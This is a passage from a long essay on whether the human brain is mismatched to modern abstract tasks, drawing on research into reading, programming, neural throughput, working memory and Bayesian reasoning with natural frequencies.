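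This explains practical reasoning better than it explains algebra. To connect the two, Pinker proposes a second ability, metaphorical abstraction, which lets people apply ways of thinking about physical things to subjects that are not physical. English uses the same construction in "the messenger went from Paris to Istanbul" and "the light went from green to red". Some inferences about movement also carry over. A thing that has moved from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X. Similarly, if Michael has given Lisa a book, Lisa owns it now and did not own it before. Pinker notes that an object's position is logically similar to the value of a variable, and this similarity extends to programming. After a program changes *x* from 3 to 7, *x* is 7 and no longer 3, and a beginner who pictures a box with new contents will get that right.

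Some evidence suggests that such metaphors are more than figures of speech. Children produce versions they cannot have heard from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", and simple spatial tasks interfere with people's thinking about time and possession. This evidence falls far short of showing that mathematicians reason about groups or integrals with machinery for space and force, and Pinker offers the idea as a hypothesis.

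If the cognitive niche is real, one of the ancestral tasks was solving problems nobody had met before, which is another reason, besides Laland and Brown's, to doubt step 3 of the mismatch argument.

### Abilities that need schooling

Wallace's puzzle also overstates how naturally abstract thought comes to people, a point Pinker calls a key part of the answer. In most times and places, people's arithmetic has consisted of "one", "two" and "many", plus a rough sense of larger amounts. Untaught intuitions about motion are closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's mechanics. A few people invented modern arithmetic and mechanics, and others can learn them, but only with teaching.

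*The Evolved Mind and Modern Education* (Geary, 2024) bases a theory of schooling on the difference between cognitive universals and evolutionarily novel abilities. Children everywhere acquire the universals, such as language, without lessons. Geary proposes that people create the novel abilities, such as reading, writing and mathematics, by deliberately directing attention to universal abilities and using them in new ways, as when a child learns to connect speech with marks on a page.

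Hunting is an ancestral skill that can still take decades to master, so the difficulty of a school subject is a poor measure of how far it is from what the brain evolved to do. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers in which men ate more calories than they produced until the age of 18, and their output did not peak until 32. Algebra differs from hunting mainly in that most children will not pick it up from the people around them.

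Children's learning environments may explain more of their ability to read and do mathematics than Pinker allows. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a view in which an ape-like mind needed only small changes to its social tolerance, attention, working memory and self-control. Generations of people then built stable, well-organised environments in which children could develop these abilities. On this view, Wallace was wrong to locate the whole capacity for mathematics in the brain, because much of it depends on notation, textbooks and teachers.

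### Neuronal recycling: the case of reading

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that learning a cultural skill such as reading converts an existing brain circuit to a new use, which they call neuronal recycling. Dehaene explains the reasoning in his lecture slides for the Collège de France. Genes tightly constrain the architecture of the primate brain but leave some room for learning, and a cultural invention can take hold only if it fits within those limits. Cultures should therefore share features that reflect the brain's constraints, and the strengths and weaknesses of the older circuits should affect how quickly people learn the new skill.

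The circuit for reading lies in the left hemisphere, towards the back of the underside of the brain, among regions that recognise objects and faces. Dehaene explains in Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word* that the monkey brain already contains neurons that respond preferentially to shapes like T, L and Y. These shapes are common in natural scenes, for instance where one object's edge passes behind another's, so they are useful for recognising things. Writing systems use many of the same shapes, which suggests that scribes settled on marks the visual system already handled well.

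Several brain regions can recognise shapes, but the one that recognises letters also has connections suited to reading. According to the Paris Brain Institute, Bouhali and colleagues traced this region's wiring and found strong links to areas for understanding and producing speech. The neighbouring region for faces connects instead to systems for emotion and social life.

As children learn to read, the region, which researchers call the visual word form area, begins to respond to letters in the script they are taught. In practised readers it responds to a written word wherever the word appears and whether it is in capitals or small letters, according to a 2011 review by Dehaene and Cohen. According to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, the area is at or near the same site in all good readers, whatever writing system they use. The same account describes a patient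 with epilepsy who lost the ability to read after surgeons removed this area, which is better evidence than any scan that reading depends on it.

The older function might weaken as a result. Studies have found that adults who can read respond more strongly to print at this site, and slightly less strongly to faces, than adults who never learned. But the readers also had stronger visual responses across a wider area. Not every later study has found the weaker response to faces, and any loss seems to be small.

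A tendency of the old circuit can also interfere with the new skill. Treating mirror images as the same object is useful for recognising a cup whichever way its handle points. But the letters b and d differ only by reflection, and many children confuse them for a year or two before training overcomes this tendency.

Critics of the word form area argued that the region has several functions besides reading, and that its response to words might come from signals sent back by language areas. Evidence from blind people is a harder challenge for any purely visual account. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, report that the areas for letters and for written numbers have the same locations in blind people. Visual experience therefore cannot determine these locations, and writing is too recent for evolution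 to have done so. Hannagan and colleagues suggest that the locations depend on existing connections, a preference for certain shapes, or both. The findings in blind people fit the evidence about wiring to speech areas particularly well. They also suggest that "recycling a visual circuit" is too narrow a description, since the tissue can apparently process letters and numbers with input from another sense.

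### Arithmetic

Arithmetic has a clearer evolutionary precursor than writing. Monkeys have neurons in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, that respond to the number of dots in a display. People have a similar approximate sense of quantity, which lets them tell that one tree has more fruit than another but not distinguish 87 from 88.

Exact arithmetic requires more than children's first sense of "one, two, many". Pinker suggests that children extend this sense by noticing an analogy between growing amounts, positions along a line, and the order of the counting words. In his account, they use their understanding of space and language to build a number system that is not already part of either.

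More advanced mathematics goes beyond the sense of quantity. Mathematical statements without digits or arithmetic, such as those about topology, still activate much of the same frontoparietal network, the set of frontal and parietal regions involved in logic, mathematics and other demanding reasoning. If these regions only estimated quantities, such statements should have little effect on them. Researchers have also found most of the brain's response to computer code in this network.

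### Programming: two studies from 2020

Programming is a good test of recycling because it is recent and could plausibly reuse either of two older circuits. Code resembles language in having words, a grammar and nested phrases. It also resembles logic, because programmers manipulate arbitrary symbols according to explicit rules.

Two teams compared these possibilities in studies published in 2020. Both used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Much of the brain is active whatever a person is doing, so researchers have to compare activity during the task they are studying with activity during a control task. The two teams chose different control tasks.

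Ivanova and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, wanted to separate reading code from carrying out the operations it describes. Someone who reads a program that adds three numbers must understand the notation and then do the addition. Their control task described the same operations in ordinary sentences. Subtracting the brain's response to the sentences from its response to the code left mainly the effect of the code. They scanned 24 adults who knew Python, a text-based language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr, in which children aged five to seven make cartoons by arranging coloured icons. Participants had to predict what each program would do.

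Brain regions vary in position from person to person, so Ivanova and colleagues located the two candidate networks separately in each participant. They identified the frontoparietal network, which they call the multiple demand system, using a test of memory for the positions of squares. They identified the language network by comparing brain activity when participants read sentences with activity when they read strings of invented words.

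The frontoparietal network responded strongly to both programming languages, Python and ScratchJr, and more strongly to code than to the matching sentences. Difficulty probably does not explain this, because people generally took longer over the sentences. The language network responded much less to code than to sentences. It responded more to Python than to invented words, but this was not true of ScratchJr. In half of the Python problems, the team replaced the English names with Japanese ones that most participants could not understand. This made no difference to the language network's response, so its weak response to Python was probably not a response to familiar words.

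Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, tested 15 expert programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Each participant studied a five-line Python function for 24 seconds, saw an input, and then judged whether a proposed output was correct. In the control task, they memorised functions with the words and symbols scrambled within each line. This control removes less than Ivanova's, because the difference in brain activity between the two tasks reflects both understanding the code and working through what it does.

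Real code activated a frontoparietal network, mainly in the left hemisphere. The same participants also did problems in logic, algebra and sentence comprehension, and a simple attention task in which they picked the odd one out of three digits. A typical logic problem asked whether "if either not Z or not Y then X" was consistent with "if not X then both Z and Y". Activity for code overlapped most with activity for logic. Its overlaps with algebra, language and the attention task were smaller and did not differ significantly from one another.

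Liu and colleagues also tried to decode what kind of program a person was reading. Half of the real functions contained a "for" loop, which repeats an instruction for each item in a series, and half an "if" conditional, which carries out an instruction only when a condition holds. The team trained a classifier to tell the two apart from patterns of brain activity and tested it on data it had not seen. Its accuracy was 64.7 per cent using activity in the frontal region and 67.4 per cent using the intraparietal sulcus, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Early visual areas gave only 55.7 per cent, so the appearance of the code is unlikely to explain the whole result. The frontoparietal network therefore carries some information about what the program does, and is not active merely because the person is concentrating.

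The studies found that reading code relies mostly on the frontoparietal network and much less on the language network, but they differ on how specialised this processing is. Ivanova and colleagues found no region that responded more strongly to code itself than to other demanding tasks, and they describe the resources involved as general. Liu and colleagues found that brain activity for code resembled activity for logic more than activity for a simple attention task, which suggests something narrower than general effort. Both conclusions rest on small samples and very short programs, and neither study tested finding a bug in a large codebase.

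### Following students through their first course

Scans of expert programmers cannot show whether their brains represented loops and conditionals before they learned to program. Liu and Bedny (2025) tested this in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* by scanning 22 college students before and after a one-semester introduction to Python. The students read pseudocode, which describes algorithms in plain English, before the course and Python functions after it.

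The same left-sided frontoparietal network responded in both cases. Its activity patterns distinguished "for" loops from "if" conditionals both before the course, when the students had only the English descriptions, and after it.

It could still be that the brain distinguishes loops from conditionals in one way before the course and in an unrelated way afterwards. Liu and Bedny used representational similarity analysis to check. In its usual form, this method takes the activity patterns for two items *i* and *j*, computes their correlation *r*, and defines the distance between them as

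*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *r*(*i*, *j*)

Doing this for every pair gives a table of distances, and researchers can compare the tables from two occasions even if the patterns look different. In an invented example, two loops are 0.2 apart before the course, and each is about 0.7 from a conditional. Afterwards the distances are 0.3 and 0.8, so the two tables have much the same structure, with the loops close together and the conditional further away. Liu describes a table of this kind in *Unleash our inner programmers, without AI*. It records how similar the algorithms are in what they do. The analysis found shared information before and after the course, and Liu and Bedny conclude that programming reuses existing representations of logical algorithms.

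This study is the best evidence so far that programming recycles older circuits, because it followed the same people as they learned to program. It does not show when those circuits acquired their abilities. In *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, an account from Johns Hopkins University, Rosen (2025) quotes Bedny as saying of the capacity to code, "We might even be born with it." However, the students had spent more than a decade at school, where they had followed instructions, solved equations and read many sentences containing "if". Their representations of algorithms could come partly from that education. A study of adults with little schooling, or of young children, could help to separate the two explanations. Rosen also states that the same groups of neurons were active before and after the students learned to program, but fMRI cannot establish this, because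 each point in a scan combines the activity of many thousands of neurons.

The language network may play a larger part in programming than earlier results suggested. In *Language as "assistive technology" for programming*, Liu and Bedny (2025) tested 30 students who had finished the same kind of course. The network was only weakly active, as before, but its activity patterns differed between loops and conditionals in both Python and English, and its response peaked earlier than that of the reasoning network. They propose that the language network produces a quick gist of the algorithm, which the reasoning regions then work through in detail.

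### A general capacity or borrowed circuits?

One can read these results as evidence against the mismatch argument. The frontoparietal network handles logic, algebra, Python and cartoon icons, and the students needed only a semester to start using it for code. Liu and colleagues suggest that this network may be unusually flexible throughout life. If selection produced a system for holding arbitrary items in mind and applying rules to them, then programming is one more use of that system, and we could infer little from its recent invention about how well the brain does it.

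The same results also fit the opposite reading, that programmers are making do with circuits that evolved for something else. Frontal neurons in monkeys represent the rules and variables of simple tasks, and Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that programming reuses machinery that evolved for simpler ones like these. A five-line function may not require much more of that machinery than a monkey's task does. But real software can have thousands of interacting parts, and nothing in the ancestral environment would have rewarded the ability to track them all exactly.

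The language network provides some support for this second reading. It does not take over the processing of code, even though code has nested structure and people understand nested sentences quickly and with little sense of effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may have evolved specifically for natural language, or that it may lose its flexibility before most people start to program. Either way, programmers cannot simply transfer their fluency in speech to code, and they rely instead on a network that people use for many kinds of effortful work.

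The two readings are compatible because one concerns whether people can learn a task at all and the other concerns the level they can reach at it. Reuse makes it much less surprising that people can program, which answers Wallace. It also weakens any version of step 3 that treats modern tasks as wholly foreign to the brain, because the brain evidently already uses the basic operations of repeating and choosing. But a circuit general enough to learn many tasks need not be the best design for any one of them. Ivanova and colleagues speculate that the need to keep solving new problems may prevent parts of the network from specialising in code. If so, flexibility limits how well the brain can process code, and a system that only ever had to process code could avoid that limit. They also mention that specialisation might appear after many more years of practice, or at a finer scale than fMRI can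 detect, so the limit is still conjectural.

### Why brain scans cannot measure the shortfall

These brain imaging studies measure where activity occurs and what information it carries, so they don't show how good the brain's design is for these tasks. Two programmers could have identical activity maps even if one made twice as many mistakes. Neither 2020 study found a relation between expertise and its main measures of brain activity, though with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

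The amount of activity is also a poor guide to how well a circuit suits a task, since a strong response could mean that the circuit is well suited to the task or that it has difficulty with it. In the study of expert programmers, participants took longer to answer questions about scrambled code than about real code, but scrambled code produced less activity in the network, so activity does not simply increase with difficulty.

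Decoding accuracy sets a lower limit on the information present in the brain, but it does not measure how well the person uses that information. A figure of 67 per cent depends on the scanner and the analysis as well as the brain. The programmers judged 92 per cent of the real functions correctly, which they could hardly have done if their brains had confused loops with conditionals a third of the time.

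A brain scan also provides nothing to compare the brain with, and it doesn't specify the measure, environment or limits needed to judge whether the brain's design is optimal. An ordinary laptop running Python would evaluate all of the experimental functions correctly in well under a second. People are therefore far from the best possible speed and accuracy at executing short programs, if the machine doesn't have to be made of living cells. This conclusion comes from comparing answers and times, which doesn't require brain scans.

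## Where human performance falls short: speed, working memory and probability

A laptop runs short programs far faster and more accurately than any person can, but that alone is not evidence of evolutionary mismatch. The cause could also be a limit that hampered our ancestors just as much, or the way the problem is presented. Psychologists have measured speed, working memory and reasoning about probability for decades, so these are good cases for telling the explanations apart.

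### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human throughput is about 10 bits per second. Throughput is the rate at which a person turns information into distinguishable actions or memories. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits.

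The calculation starts from the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, which information theory measures as entropy:

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of each possible action *a*. Some of this uncertainty has nothing to do with the task. If a typist presses a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91, the text is the same. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far, *H*(*A*|*C*):

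*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

For someone who makes no mistakes, the second term is zero. A fast typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The figure of one bit per character is low because English is very predictable. A letter picked at random from 26 would take 4.7 bits. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random characters. Most people type more slowly than the typist in the example. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

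Memory contests allow an estimate that doesn't depend on fast fingers. In "speed cards", a competitor looks through a shuffled pack and later has to recall the order. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, which is about 2²²⁶, so a perfect recall requires 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds:

226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds ≈ 17.7 bits per second

Zheng and Meister's full set of estimates covers a tenfold range.

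| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft | 10 |
| Aiming movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
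| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Some of the spread comes from how researchers counted bits. The table lists 13 bits per second for listening to a talk and 39 for giving one, although the words are the same. The listening figure assumes one bit per character, while the speaking figure comes from a study that removed much less of the redundancy in language. The Tetris figure is probably too low. Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 equally likely placements for a piece, or about 5.2 bits, and a top speed of three or four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits per second. "About ten" is therefore best read as somewhere between a few bits and a few tens of bits.

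In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that people take in information at about the same rate as they act on it, which suggests that muscles are not the bottleneck. In one record attempt at solving a cube blindfolded, the solver spent 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and about 7 seconds turning it. If fingers were much slower than perception, turning would take up nearly all of the time.

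### The comparison with the senses

Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits per second with about a billion bits per second of sensory input. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million cones, which gives 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of a hundred million to one between sensory input and the 10 bits perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

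The size of the ratio depends on where one measures the input. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and, by Zheng and Meister's own estimate, carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea pig retinas that, scaled up to the human eye, suggest about 10 million bits per second. Even on that figure, the ratio is a million to one.

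Most of what reaches the eye is irrelevant to any particular task, so a large gap between input and output is not in itself a defect. Artificial networks also discard nearly all of their input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reduced each picture from about 1.2 million bits to one of a thousand labels, or about 10 bits. The stronger evidence of a human shortfall is that people are slow even when more speed would help them and can rarely do two demanding things at once.

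Psychologists have tested the second point by giving people two simple tasks almost simultaneously, each with its own signal and response. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* explains that when the signals are close together, the second response is delayed, while the first is hardly affected. The delay occurs even when the tasks use different senses and muscles, so it probably arises at a central stage that selects one response at a time.

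### What the estimate leaves out

A person who trips and recovers makes a rapid series of muscle adjustments that the 10 bits do not include. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that including such unconscious signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a formal reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two researchers accept that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought, but argue that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help to control movement unconsciously and that this control accounts for most of a person's throughput.

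Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how both could be true. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires positioning the fingers, adjusting the grip and correcting for slips, but these adjustments all serve a decision that the calculation has already counted. The 10 bits therefore describe the slowest and most compressed level of control. Jiang adds that every existing measurement depends on a natural body and its usual ways of responding, so nobody has ruled out a faster internal stream of plans.

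Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from sights that a person never notices. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so a brain that fully absorbed this fact would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a fair reply to the idea that huge amounts of unnoticed detail shape the brain, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about movement. Their claim still holds for deliberate tasks, which is enough for the mismatch argument because algebra and programming are deliberate.

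### Does mismatch explain the slowness?

Zheng and Meister offer two evolutionary explanations, one of which is that human ancestors lived in a slow niche, where threats and opportunities changed gradually enough for 10 bits per second to keep them alive. This is a mismatch explanation, because a rate that was sufficient in that niche can be too slow in a faster environment.

There is little evidence so far that an animal's niche sets its speed of thought. If it does, animals that live faster should have higher throughput, but Zheng and Meister could find no measurement of the throughput of a whole fly. They made a rough estimate of 0.62 bits per second from published data on tethered flies that tried to turn as their surroundings rotated. That is about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. A fly in free flight controls much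 more than one direction of turning, so the estimate doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support it either.

The other explanation is that thought reuses circuits that evolved to steer a single body. The earliest nervous systems probably guided animals towards food and away from predators. An animal can take only one path at a time, so it had no need to work out many at once. If abstract thinking is a kind of navigation through ideas, it might have inherited the same restriction. Zheng and Meister point out that chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, even though examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Memory champions often memorise items by imagining that they walk along a familiar route and leave one at each stop.

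The memory technique shows that people are good at remembering places, but it is weaker evidence that all thinking evolved from navigation. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, thinks evolutionary history is the likely cause of the speed limit but says "We really don't know". A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause. One realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has about a billion. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need those neurons to switch rapidly between many small tasks, but nobody has properly tested this idea.

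Even if the steering explanation is right, it describes an inherited constraint rather than a mismatch. Ancestral humans would presumably also have gained from following two conversations at once or planning a hunt while watching for snakes. A trait that has always been a handicap is not mismatched, although the handicap may have grown as people took on work that rewards speed.

Throughput is also a poor measure of the quality of thinking. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about 5 bits. A grandmaster who spends three minutes on the choice has a throughput of about 0.03 bits per second, but may still find a move that a faster player would miss. The 10-bit estimate therefore supports step 4 of the mismatch argument (that the brain is probably not the best design for modern tasks) mainly for tasks in which speed matters.

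### Working memory and the state of a program

Working memory is the small store of information people keep available while using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, and *Artificial Stupidity* still uses that figure. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reconsidered the evidence and put the capacity at about four. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), a search for bottlenecks in mathematical problem-solving, cites both papers.

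The two numbers differ largely because people combine items into chunks. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 count as one item instead of four for someone who recognises the year the Second World War ended. People can also silently repeat a list to keep it in memory. Cowan's lower figure applies when an experiment prevents both chunking and repetition. Experts have more chunks to use. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters remember positions as familiar groups of pieces that beginners don't know.

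A programmer who reads code has to keep track of its state, meaning the current value of every variable. This short Python program has more state than most people can hold:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 5, 1, 4, 2, 6
for i in range(3):
    a = a + b
    b = c - b
    c = c + d
    d = e - d
    e = e + b
print(a + b + c + d + e)
```

The computer runs the five indented lines in order, three times, and always uses the latest values. The variables change as follows.

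| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| After round 2 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| After round 3 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 19 |

The program prints 60. No step in the loop is harder than 12 + 7, and a child with a pencil could fill in the table. Without a pencil, the reader has to remember six items, the five values and the round number. The instructions stay visible on the page, but after the first round the current values exist only in the reader's head. They are also arbitrary, which makes them hard to chunk.

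Mistakes then accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gets each update right 98 per cent of the time and never notices an error. The loop makes 15 updates, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent. With a thousand updates, the chance is about two in a billion. A computer avoids this problem because it stores each value in a fixed place and retrieves it exactly.

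People get around the limit with tools, some so familiar that they hardly seem like tools. A number word, for example, lets a person store "nine" as a single item. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which Pirahã participants could match even large sets of objects one to one without error, but failed as soon as they had to remember the quantity.

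Mathematical definitions do the same on a larger scale. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for a computer proof checker. A definition written out in full grows exponentially longer with each layer of earlier definitions it relies on, but the version people read stays about the same length. Programmers likewise put many lines of code into a function and give it a name. Programming languages therefore already allow for a small working memory, which is what we would expect from Laland and Brown's account of people building things to suit themselves.

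The reason for this limit is less clear. A mismatch explanation might be that our ancestors could usually check their surroundings again instead of relying on memory. A hunter who forgot which burrow had insects around it could look again, but someone who forgets the value of *d* in the second round has nowhere to look. On this view, remembering four items was enough for ancestral life but is too little for modern tasks. This would explain why writing the values down helps so much, but so would any theory on which working memory is small.

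A larger working memory might also have been useful to ancestral people, for instance in keeping track of several companions and animals during a hunt. Selection may not have produced one because the extra tissue would have used too much energy, or because the additional items would have interfered with each other. In either case, the small capacity would be a long-standing constraint that modern work has made more obvious. To support the mismatch explanation, researchers would need evidence that extra capacity brought ancestral people little benefit, and the measured limit of four items doesn't provide it.

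### A medical test in two formats

Probability is a more promising case for mismatch because psychologists have proposed a specific change in the information people receive. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) use a problem about breast cancer screening in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. One per cent of women aged forty who attend screening have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80 per cent for a woman with cancer and 9.6 per cent for a woman without it. The task is to estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

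Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

The probability is about 7.8 per cent. In an earlier study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70 and 80 per cent. Their answers were close to the test's 80 per cent success rate at detecting cancer, and they largely ignored how rare the disease is.

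The same information can also take the form of natural frequencies, which are counts of the kind a person would get by observing cases one at a time. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. Now the calculation is

8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 ≈ 0.078

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that minds evolved to handle information in this second form. They imagine an experienced physician in a society without writing, who can judge her next patient just by remembering how many patients with a certain symptom had a disease and how many did not. Foraging bumblebees, ducks and rats also behave as if they keep track of how often things happen. Percentages, by contrast, became common only in the nineteenth century. People's failures with percentages do not show that they cannot reason statistically, any more than a pocket calculator's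 failure with Roman numerals shows that it cannot multiply.

This proposal comes closer than the slow niche to meeting Li and colleagues' standard for a mismatch explanation. It identifies the mechanism's function, the input it evolved to handle, and a recent change in that input. It also makes a prediction, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage confirmed. When problems were stated in frequencies, people with no training in statistics used a Bayesian method for up to half of their answers.

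### How much natural frequencies help

Later experiments support the effect but show that half is too high. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented early results from a pooled analysis that then covered 90 effects from 30 papers. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the analysis McDowell and Jacobs published in 2017 found that, on average, 4 per cent of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24 per cent when given natural frequencies.

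Results vary with the people and the problem. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* averaged 7 per cent correct answers when given probabilities and 45 per cent when given frequencies. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody understood test results given as percentages, while nearly 30 per cent understood the same results given as frequencies. Frequencies brought a large improvement in both studies, but most people still got the answer wrong.

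Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working to see what they did when they failed. Many of those who received frequencies had converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues attribute this to schooling, since German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may come to regard simple counts as not properly mathematical. If so, some of these errors have more to do with recent education than with human evolution.

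### The rival explanation: easier arithmetic

Frequencies might help simply because they leave less to calculate, which would make them easier to use whatever conditions human brains evolved in. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage themselves point out that the frequency version requires fewer operations and uses whole numbers. In the screening example, the probability version requires two multiplications, an addition and a division, all with decimals. The frequency version requires one addition and one division, and a person can ignore the 1 per cent base rate because the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect it.

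Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compare the evolutionary account with a related rival, the nested-sets account, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*. On the nested-sets account, frequencies help because they make it clear that the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 who tested positive. People then work out the answer deliberately, whereas on the evolutionary account an evolved ability processes the frequencies automatically.

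The accounts differ on who should benefit. An automatic ability should help people who are bad with numbers about as much as those who are good with them. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to the more numerate. Sirota and colleagues also found that differences in how people think predict their performance. Both findings fit the deliberate analysis account better than the automatic ability account.

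In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6 per cent of answers were correct when participants read probabilities in a text, and 22 per cent when they saw them in a tree diagram. With frequencies, 42 per cent were correct with text and 60 per cent with a tree. Showing the structure of the problem therefore helps even without frequencies, as the nested-sets account predicts. Frequencies still have a large advantage when both formats come with a diagram, but that could be because readers of a probability tree have to do all the multiplication themselves.

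None of this rules out an evolved sensitivity to frequencies. A written summary of 1,000 cases is a modern invention, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's imaginary physician met her patients over a lifetime. Someone might learn well from experience and still struggle with a paragraph about it. But the experiments that produced the 4 and 24 per cent used written problems, and they cannot separate the effect of an evolved preference for counts from the effect of easier arithmetic. A fair test would change only whether people receive the information as frequencies, and hold the arithmetic and the visible structure constant.

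### Davis's objection: why are novels easy?

The physicist Brian Greene once told *The New Yorker* that mathematics "is not what our brains evolved to do", since nobody needed imaginary numbers to escape from a lion. In *Math and the Caveman Imagination*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replies that this doesn't explain why mathematics is hard, because reading novels, singing songs and telling jokes were equally useless against lions, yet most people find them easy and pleasant.

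Davis notes that experience with artificial intelligence suggests mathematics is easier, in absolute terms, than understanding a story, because computers need far less computation to do basic mathematics.

Davis also points out that people find some mathematics hard even though it would probably have been useful to early humans. Early humans saw parabolas whenever they threw a stone and spherical geometry whenever they looked at the night sky. They never came across a magic ring, yet modern readers get through several volumes about magic rings more happily than a few dozen pages about parabolas. Davis adds that small working memories and unreliable long-term memories must have been a nuisance in ancestral life too, so a poor fit with modern conditions cannot fully explain them.

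A defender of mismatch can reply that novels, though new, rely on old abilities. A novel is language about people and their motives, and people have presumably been gossiping for a very long time. Jokes and songs may also be ancient. Geary's distinction between universal and evolutionarily novel abilities would put much of what a novel's reader does in the universal group. Someone who catches a ball handles its parabolic path very well, but they use the kind of unconscious control that the 10-bit estimate leaves out, and this skill doesn't give them an equation for the path.

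This reply is reasonable, but it can easily become circular. If we decide that a task is close to ancestral ones because people find it easy, we cannot use that closeness to explain why they find it easy. We need independent evidence of which abilities are old, such as whether children everywhere acquire them without lessons. We must then identify an operation that mathematics requires and novels don't, and show that the brain performs it badly.

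One possible reason mathematics is harder than following a story is that it requires exactness over many steps. A reader who forgets the colour of a character's horse can still follow the plot because the rest of the text makes up for the lost detail, whereas forgetting a minus sign leads to the wrong answer. If so, stories should become hard when every arbitrary detail matters, and mathematics should become easier when people don't have to remember the intermediate steps. Logic puzzles about five neighbours with different pets, drinks and house colours fit the first prediction, since they involve characters and everyday objects but most people need a pencil to solve them.

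Even that would only trace the difficulty to a limit on memory. To make it a mismatch explanation, someone would also have to show that ancestral life seldom required long chains of exact steps, so the limit mattered less then than it does now. Davis would still want to know how the mind carries out these tasks before accepting any account of why it evolved to find some of them hard. He quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who came to agree with Francis Crick that we must find out how a structure is built before asking what it was for.

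## How efficient the brain is, and how much computing it does

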